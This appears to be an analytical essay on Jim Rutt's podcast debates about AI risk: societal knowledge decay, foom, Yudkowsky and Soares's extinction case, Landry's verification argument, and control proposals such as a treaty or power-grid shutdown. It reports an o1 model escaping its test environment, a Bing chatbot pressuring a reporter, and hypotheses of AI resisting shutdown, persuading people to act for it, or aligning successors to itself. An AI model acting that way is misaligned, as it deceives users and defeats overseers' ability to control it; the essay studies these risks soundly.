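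Rutt had some experience of this kind of power. The day after Joe Biden's inauguration in 2021, Facebook deleted the accounts of the three people who ran its Game B group, including Rutt, and allowed no appeal. It reversed the decision twelve hours later, after the podcaster Joe Rogan and others protested. Rutt told the story to John Robb, a former Air Force pilot who writes about strategy, in the Jim Rutt Show episode *John Robb on How a Networked Organization Blitzed D.C.* Robb had feared what he called "the long night", in which platforms use AI to moderate billions of people at once and nobody can challenge the approved view.

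Rutt's defence is that no large company has to run the filter. He expected that within two or three years people could run a model as good as the best ones from 2025 on their own computers, and that a group of 100,000 could afford to build its own. Stein called this an "auto cult generator", and Rutt had been about to say the same thing. A filter that a group fully controls can remove unwelcome facts as easily as sludge. So personal info agents might protect people from the platforms but leave them with less shared knowledge. They would also add another layer between people, the danger that Rutt had dropped from his list.

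### The likeliest failure

In 2023 Rutt wouldn't tell Greenberg which risk worried him most. When Crowe asked him a similar question, he chose the decay of knowledge combined with outdated government as the most likely cause of a major failure. He thought that conspiracy theories, disinformation and sludge could leave the public unable to judge where society was going. He didn't expect the American system of government to make up for the public's confusion. That system dates from 1787, when by his account the largest company in the country had 100 employees.

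The two problems plausibly make each other worse, since confused voters choose worse officials and bad officials do little about the confusion. But Rutt's evidence was mostly a sense that everything was going wrong more often, along with the change in how people thought about vaccines during the pandemic. He attributed that change to the internet, and it came before ChatGPT. It shows that the decay can happen, but not how much AI adds to it.

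Rutt's one dated prediction was that the 2024 US presidential election might go to whichever side was better at using LLMs for personalised propaganda. Robb explained the result differently, telling Rutt in March 2025 that Donald Trump's campaign had hardly mattered and that people with huge online followings had put him in office, above all Musk, who had more than 200 million followers. Rutt added that Rogan's interview with Trump had drawn 57 million viewers, against about four and a half million for Fox News's best prime-time shows.

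An interview that 57 million people watch is nearly the opposite of a message written for one voter. Robb's account is one analyst's reading, and he would have had trouble seeing propaganda that reached voters individually. Still, his account does not support the idea that personalisation would decide the election.

### The acceleration argument

The acceleration of Game A connects the whole list to the metacrisis. Rutt credited the argument to Daniel Schmachtenberger, an independent thinker on the future of civilisation, who discusses it with the podcaster Nate Hagens in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023). As Rutt put it to Crowe, it has three steps:

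1. Game A is on course to end itself, through climate change, an engineered virus, nanotechnology, AI or something else. At its old speed it might have had as long as 60 years.
2. AI makes Game A run faster.
3. If it now runs twice as fast, perhaps 30 years remain.

An AI that only helps companies design products, sell them and run their factories would be enough for this to work, even if nobody misused AI and no machine became superintelligent. Rutt illustrated the second step with Blackwell, a chip design that Nvidia had announced two days earlier. It came with tools to help Nvidia's suppliers design chips and its customers design data centres, so it could speed up their businesses as well as Nvidia's.

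Rutt called the 60 years a guess and gave no calculation for it. The first step also assumes that Game A can't repair itself, though it sometimes does. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and in Rutt's own story about spam, companies fixed a problem for ordinary commercial reasons.

The halving is just as uncertain. Rutt introduced it with the word "suppose", and it requires the dangerous parts of Game A to double in speed. AI had tripled his speed at writing software, but faster programming doesn't make carbon dioxide build up three times as fast. The time left depends on which disaster would come first. It could be less than 30 years if that is an engineered virus and AI makes one much easier to create, or nearly 60 if it is a slow process that AI barely affects.

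AI may also speed up remedies, an objection Rutt himself raised in 2023. He told Greenberg that Schmachtenberger underestimated how much AI would help the "periphery", meaning people outside the big companies, including those working on alternatives to Game A. Open-source models would give them the same tools. As evidence, he said PCs had destroyed every computer company that existed before 1977 except IBM. That's an exaggeration, since Hewlett-Packard became one of the largest PC makers. He thought it quite possible that the help to the periphery would more than offset the acceleration, but he didn't mention this when he explained the argument to Crowe.

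His example doesn't fully support his point. The small firms that won the PC market became the new giants and went on competing in the same way, so the periphery replaced the leading companies but not Game A. Many of the remedies are also agreements, laws and habits, which AI may speed up much less than it does software. Rutt told Stein in 2025 that social systems were adapting far more slowly than technology. If that's right, the argument holds even without the figures of 60 and 30 years.

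### Game B and deep peace

In response, Rutt proposed Game B, which he described to Greenberg as a stable society whose economy doesn't depend on growth. People would keep learning about the universe and getting better at things without using more and more of the Earth's resources.

Such a society would have to offer people something better than shopping. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke argues that many people lost their sense of purpose when the Enlightenment undermined belief in a world beyond this one. Members of Rutt's circle add that people without purpose are easier for advertisers to manipulate. Vervaeke recommends combining practices, including meditation and martial arts, that help people see the world more clearly. Rutt wasn't fully convinced, partly because most Americans probably still believe in another world.

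Rutt was more taken with a suggestion from the software executive Peter Wang that modern life is full of choices with no real consequences, such as which of 200 shampoos to buy. Rutt decided that the crisis had never bothered him because he had run businesses and owned a farm. If Wang is right, giving more decisions to AI could make the problem worse by leaving people only the inconsequential ones.

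Rutt found a harder problem in late 2022 while preparing to present Game B to a possible funder. He thought military power had depended on economic and technological power since at least 1914, so a country that stopped growing would become weaker than its rivals even if nobody went to war. Game B therefore needs what he called deep peace, in which war is so unthinkable that no country plans its economy around defence.

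Greenberg pointed out that deep peace would have to survive a country that cheats. Rutt suggested that governments might have to give up all secrets, so that any citizen could read any document and inspect any building. The world would also need an agreed series of responses to anyone who prepared for war, modelled on how small bands of hunter-gatherers dealt with a would-be dictator. The band laughed at him, then ignored him, then exiled him, and killed him if he came back. Rutt offered this as a possible minimum and said he didn't know how to get to deep peace in the first place.

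## Can superintelligence be made safe, and who should control it?

In February 2009 Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, gave a talk in Santa Fe on the dangers of superhuman AI. Rutt called the talk "a real eye opener". About two months later he discussed the subject with Salamon and Yudkowsky at the institute's group house in San Jose, where the economist Robin Hanson joined them.

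In a conversation with Soares in October 2025, Rutt argued for foom. He said human memory and reasoning are so weak that even a machine loosely modelled on a human mind could be far more capable than a human. Drawing on his years as a phone hacker, he added that a clever enough computer could talk people into doing the work for it, so it wouldn't have to break into anything.

Rutt had told the story differently in March 2023, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. There he dated the conversation to about 2004 and placed himself "in the middle", between Yudkowsky's fast takeoff and Hanson's very slow one. The later date is more believable because he ties it to Salamon's talk. His position is harder to determine. In 2019 he told Hanson he was unsure about foom, and by the 2023 conversation he expected a fast takeoff "at some point".

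The limits of human intelligence show that machines could become much smarter than us, but not how quickly. Rutt granted that the speed depends on how hard the engineering is, and Soares added that it depends on when AIs can do the engineering themselves.

Hanson explained his doubts about foom in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP2 Robin Hanson* (2019). Foom needs a few simple ideas that each bring a huge improvement and lead to the next, but he thought most innovation came in much smaller steps. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in 20 years. The median answer was 5 to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. Rutt guessed 20 to 80 years. Hanson was also wary of calling something "smarter" without considering its cost, since a hundred people together are smarter than one but cost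 a hundred times as much.

The forecast of centuries has held up badly. The point about lumps has held up better, because language models owe much of their progress to steady increases in computing power and data. But Soares described the transformer, the network design behind these models, as a fairly small change to the existing literature that suddenly enabled machines to talk. Foom would need another modest idea with enormous effects. Hanson remained calm about foom, and in 2023 the podcaster Hanania reported in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world below 1%.

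### Yudkowsky's case

Rutt remembered Yudkowsky saying in 2009 that he could solve alignment mathematically if he had six weeks alone in his room. Soares, who wasn't there, suspected a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky later became much gloomier. In March 2024 Rutt read out Yudkowsky's view that if anyone builds a superintelligence in anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die" (The Jim Rutt Show).

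Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. They argue that developers don't write a modern AI line by line, but write a program that adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the system does well in training. Training rewards good behaviour, but it doesn't determine what the system will pursue once it is much more capable. Whatever it pursues, it will do better if nobody switches it off or changes its aims, and it may have other uses for the resources people live on, so it could harm people without hating them. They also argue that people would enjoy only a small share of the possible futures, so a machine that isn't aiming for one of those will almost certainly bring about a different one.

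Rutt signed the one-sentence 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Soares and Yudkowsky signed too, but thought it a severe understatement, because a nuclear weapon doesn't try to escape or make itself more explosive. Rutt told Crowe he had never seen a convincing plan for preserving humanity in a foom. When Crowe suggested Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people, Rutt called that a "first grader level" solution. He argued that a program is a pattern in memory, that hackers alter memory all the time, and that a superintelligence would be a far better hacker.

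### Landry and Rice's theorem

Landry thinks nobody can make AGI safe, even in principle. He relies heavily on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

A perfect safety checker is impossible because it could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. To test whether a program stops, someone could write a second program that runs the first in isolation and does something dangerous if the first finishes. The second program is dangerous only if the first stops, so checking whether the second is safe would reveal whether the first stops.

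Landry lists five things that people would need to do to assure the safety of an AI:

- know what inputs it will receive;
- model how it works inside;
- predict its outputs;
- judge whether those outputs are safe;
- block the dangerous inputs or outputs.

He argues that people can't do any of these well enough to meet even the kind of standard regulators set for aircraft. In his second conversation with Rutt, on The Jim Rutt Show, he said that in the general case nobody could assert that a system would be even 10% aligned for ten minutes.

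Rice's theorem rules out a checker only "in the general case", meaning one that works for all programs. It doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Engineers can also stick to designs that they know how to check. The theorem doesn't cover a single pass through an LLM, which always finishes and has a finite, though astronomically large, number of possible inputs. A model that runs in a loop with unlimited memory is a harder case. Large networks are still extremely difficult to verify, but the theorem doesn't show that verifying them is impossible.

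Rutt made a similar point in reply. He said nobody can guarantee that a bridge will survive a magnitude 11 earthquake or a 500-mile-an-hour wind, so engineers reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. Landry's answer was a better argument than the theorem. He said engineers can do this because they have equations that predict how a bridge will behave, and nobody has anything comparable for AI.

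Rutt then proposed sending a model a million prompts and studying the responses. If a million independent tests produced no failures, the testers could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about three in a million, because a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. A company might accept that rate for customer service. But a model answering a billion requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day, and even one failure of the kind Yudkowsky fears would be too many.

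The figure also holds only for inputs like the ones in the test. Landry objected that the model changes its own future inputs. People publish what it writes, developers train the next model on that text, and users change what they ask. Developers can test each new version, but the old results lose their value. No test of a single model would reveal a danger that builds up slowly across many systems and the society using them.

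Landry's main fear is this slow build-up, which he calls substrate needs convergence. He means that artificial systems gradually come to serve the conditions they need to last and spread. Rutt worked through an example with 10,000 near-AGIs in 2050, of which only a few tend to expand. By 2100 those few dominate, just as cells that could reproduce replaced cells that couldn't. Companies and armies speed this up because they want better machines, and they remove people from the work as they go. Chip factories already have to keep dust and moisture from people out of their clean rooms. Landry thought this could happen even if the machines were only a tenth as smart as people.

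Rutt suggested forbidding machines to modify themselves or to expand without human direction, and keeping people in the supply chain so that they could always turn the machines off. He said that in 2035 he might start a crackpot religion that persuaded everyone to give up electricity. Landry agreed that barriers would work for a while, but argued that every barrier eventually leaks and that each leak lets the machines become a little better at persisting. People might not notice the change over two or three generations, he said.

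Selection doesn't have to produce machines that are bad for people, as long as people choose which machines to copy. The wolves that got on with humans became dogs, and dogs now vastly outnumber wolves. Landry's argument depends on people losing that choice. He gave plausible commercial and military reasons why they might, but those are multipolar traps, which make an outcome more likely but not certain. He still put the risk over the next thousand years at 99.99% or more. Rutt didn't go that far, but he accepted that Landry had found a second ratchet, in which competition would keep pushing towards takeoff until it happened, even if Hanson was right that it needed centuries.

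### Arguing with Soares

Rutt told Soares at the start that he was famous for pushing back, and he did at almost every step. He thought Soares overstated how opaque neural networks are. Rutt had found interesting things inside small networks himself, and researchers with more resources were finding more. Anthropic, for example, had located a pattern inside its Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened the pattern, Claude mentioned the bridge in every conversation.

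Soares wasn't impressed by progress in understanding AI models. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that it loved him and tried to break up his marriage. Soares had yet to see anyone explain in detail what had happened inside it, although it was perhaps a hundred times smaller than current models. When Rutt suggested that understanding had risen "from zero to two", Soares said it was more like going from one out of a hundred to two out of a thousand. On those made-up numbers, researchers know twice as much as before, but the share of the system they understand has fallen from 1% to 0.2%. Rutt proposed that Soares's institute define a "Soares threshold", the level of understanding that would make him worry less. This was a good request, because without a threshold it's hard to know what progress would count.

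They also disagreed about whether AIs will want things. Soares uses "want" to describe behaviour, such as steering towards a result and finding another way when blocked. He expects competent AIs to behave this way because difficult work requires it. His example was o1, an OpenAI model trained heavily on maths problems. In a security test, it was supposed to break into a server, but somebody had forgotten to start it. The model found a way out of the test environment, started the server from outside, and added a command that handed over the data it was meant to steal.

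Rutt asked what was wrong with giving AIs goals, when a self-driving car has the goal of delivering its passenger without killing anyone. Soares replied that developers can train a system towards a goal but can't be sure it will acquire that goal. He gave the example of evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for rich food and sex. People later invented Oreos and birth control, which let them satisfy those tastes in ways that don't help pass on their genes.

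The analogy has limits because developers inspect their results and try again, which evolution never did. In the o1 case, the model persisted and found a shortcut, but it did so to get the data its testers had told it to get. The case is better evidence that capable systems work around obstacles than that they'll develop strange aims of their own.

Rutt's most original objection was that companies run LLMs inside orchestration code rather than turning them loose. If the goals are in that code, which people can read, the model's own tendencies may hardly matter. Soares thought this would last only while models were weak. He described an agent as roughly a chatbot plus three lines of code that remind it of its overall goal, and said companies were doing all they could to make agents succeed. Rutt said there was "something to that", but replied that corporate work already has a structure, and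 an AI would have to be very smart to find a better one. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, which supports Soares's view. Rutt had also mentioned that AIs were writing a lot of the orchestration code, which weakens his objection if nobody reads what they write.

He then asked whether an AI well short of superintelligence might solve alignment, much as AlphaFold, a specialised program, had learned to predict the shapes of proteins. In the 2000s Yudkowsky had written a scenario in which a superintelligence used protein folding to build its own technology. Critics objected that even a superintelligence might not manage the protein folding step, which AlphaFold later did. Soares answered that AlphaFold could learn from many proteins whose shapes scientists already knew. He said there was no similar stock of solved alignment problems to learn from, and people might accept a wrong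 solution and find out too late. He also argued that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would probably notice that its preferences differed from ours, and might align its successor with its own preferences.

Rutt called the last step "a little bit of sleight of hand" and asked why a system built for alignment research would discover desires of its own and side with a different machine. Soares said he was imagining something much more capable than an LLM, with more coherent drives, but this assumes he was right in their earlier dispute about wanting. Soares's point about checking doesn't need that assumption, but it applies less to smaller tasks whose results people can verify. AI could therefore help with alignment research well before anyone trusted it to solve the whole problem.

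### The treaty and the priesthood

Soares compared the AI companies to five people roped together on a foggy night, somewhere near a cliff. Each step forward earns money and military power, so nobody wants to be left behind, but if one goes over, they all die. He wants governments to stop everyone at once by treaty. An international body would monitor specialised AI chips and make sure nobody used them for larger training runs. Existing models could keep running. Anyone could own up to eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost more than $100,000, without being monitored. The treaty would also ban much of the research into making AI smarter or able to run on less hardware.

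Rutt said this sounded like "a goddamn tyranny", especially if it stopped people working on something like OpenCog. Soares pointed out that governments already ban private uranium enrichment and restrict work on dangerous viruses, and most people never notice. He also mentioned Leo Szilard, who persuaded other physicists to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret from Hitler. Rutt said that hadn't worked too well, since the Americans had the bomb within a few years, though Szilard had been trying to keep it from Germany.

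Rutt tentatively concluded that the treaty was a mistake. The companies are racing commercially and their governments militarily, and each race drives the other. He thought a treaty was very unlikely to overcome both. If it failed, its supporters would have put effort into it that could have gone into preventing people from making weapons with existing AI. Soares didn't think attention was so limited. In his experience, politicians who realise that AI can be powerful start to notice both dangers, and many still thought of AI as chatbots. He wanted people to say honestly that a ban would be best, and then propose something else if they couldn't get it.

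Rutt's alternative was a "priesthood of the power supply". Its priests would supervise every facility that can generate a megawatt or more, and the electricity going into any site with more than eight H100s. If they saw something dangerous, they could use secret codes to cut the connections into data centres. If that wasn't enough, they could shut off the power to a region or the whole world. AI could keep advancing in the meantime, so he hoped that companies and governments would accept the plan. He admitted that it would be almost as hard to negotiate as a ban. Soares thought it was even less likely to work.

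It also fits badly with Rutt's own estimate that a symbolic AGI might need only a thousand ordinary processor cores. Such a machine could draw about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as one server with eight H100s, but it wouldn't contain any H100s, so the priests would have no reason to look at it. They could still black out the region if they knew where the machine was, but a small generator would keep it running. They might have a better chance of catching it while it was being grown, if that took much more power than running it. Soares's treaty deals with this problem by banning the research, which is the part Rutt disliked most.

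The priests, a few officials with secret codes, would have to recognise the danger and act, perhaps within hours in a foom, knowing that a blackout would kill people in hospitals. In 2009 Rutt had argued that a superhuman machine could talk people into almost anything, and these officials would be obvious first targets.

### Open source and closed groups

A priesthood is also an odd proposal from Rutt, who disliked small, closed groups. In March 2024 he told Crowe that researchers disagreed over whether a few organisations should control the first AGIs or many people should have them. He said his heart leaned towards open source. He didn't trust the Chinese army with an AGI, and trusted the US National Security Agency only a little more.

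This preference explains why he signed the open letter of March 2023, which asked the leading companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He supported the pause less to slow AI down than to give open-source developers, who were still behind GPT-4, time to catch up, which would make it less likely that one company would take most of the market. He didn't expect the companies to agree.

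Openness protects against a monopoly but does much less against the dangers Rutt discussed with Yudkowsky and Soares. Once a developer releases an open model, nobody can recall it, and anyone can remove its safeguards, including somebody who wants help with a biological weapon. Landry doubted that openness would even keep power dispersed for long. When Rutt compared open models to the PC and the early internet, Landry replied that Facebook and Google came next.

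Goertzel's alternative goes beyond publishing code to running SingularityNET, a network where anyone can create, share and charge for AI services. He told Rutt on The Jim Rutt Show that the idea goes back to WebMind, his attempt in the late 1990s to spread many AI agents across the internet so that intelligence would emerge from their cooperation. The company ran out of money in 2001. If AGI did arise from a network like that, no company or army would own all of it, and nobody could switch all of it off.

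Rutt thought people might one day tell an AI roughly how much food and clothing they wanted and let it plan production. Landry asked how they would know it wasn't quietly favouring itself. Rutt said they would have to watch it very carefully, and that technology would soon make everything visible anyway. Landry replied that whoever can see everything has power over everyone else, and that people would need some way to control the watchers.

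Rutt had little hope that legislators would provide one. He told Crowe that expecting Congress to pass reasonable laws about the path to superintelligence was mostly wishful thinking, since he had watched its members ask embarrassing questions about social media, a simpler subject. In 2025 he told Soares that the political system selects for "sociopathic idiots", though he made an exception for David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser. Yet the priesthood would need those politicians to create it and to agree on it with China.
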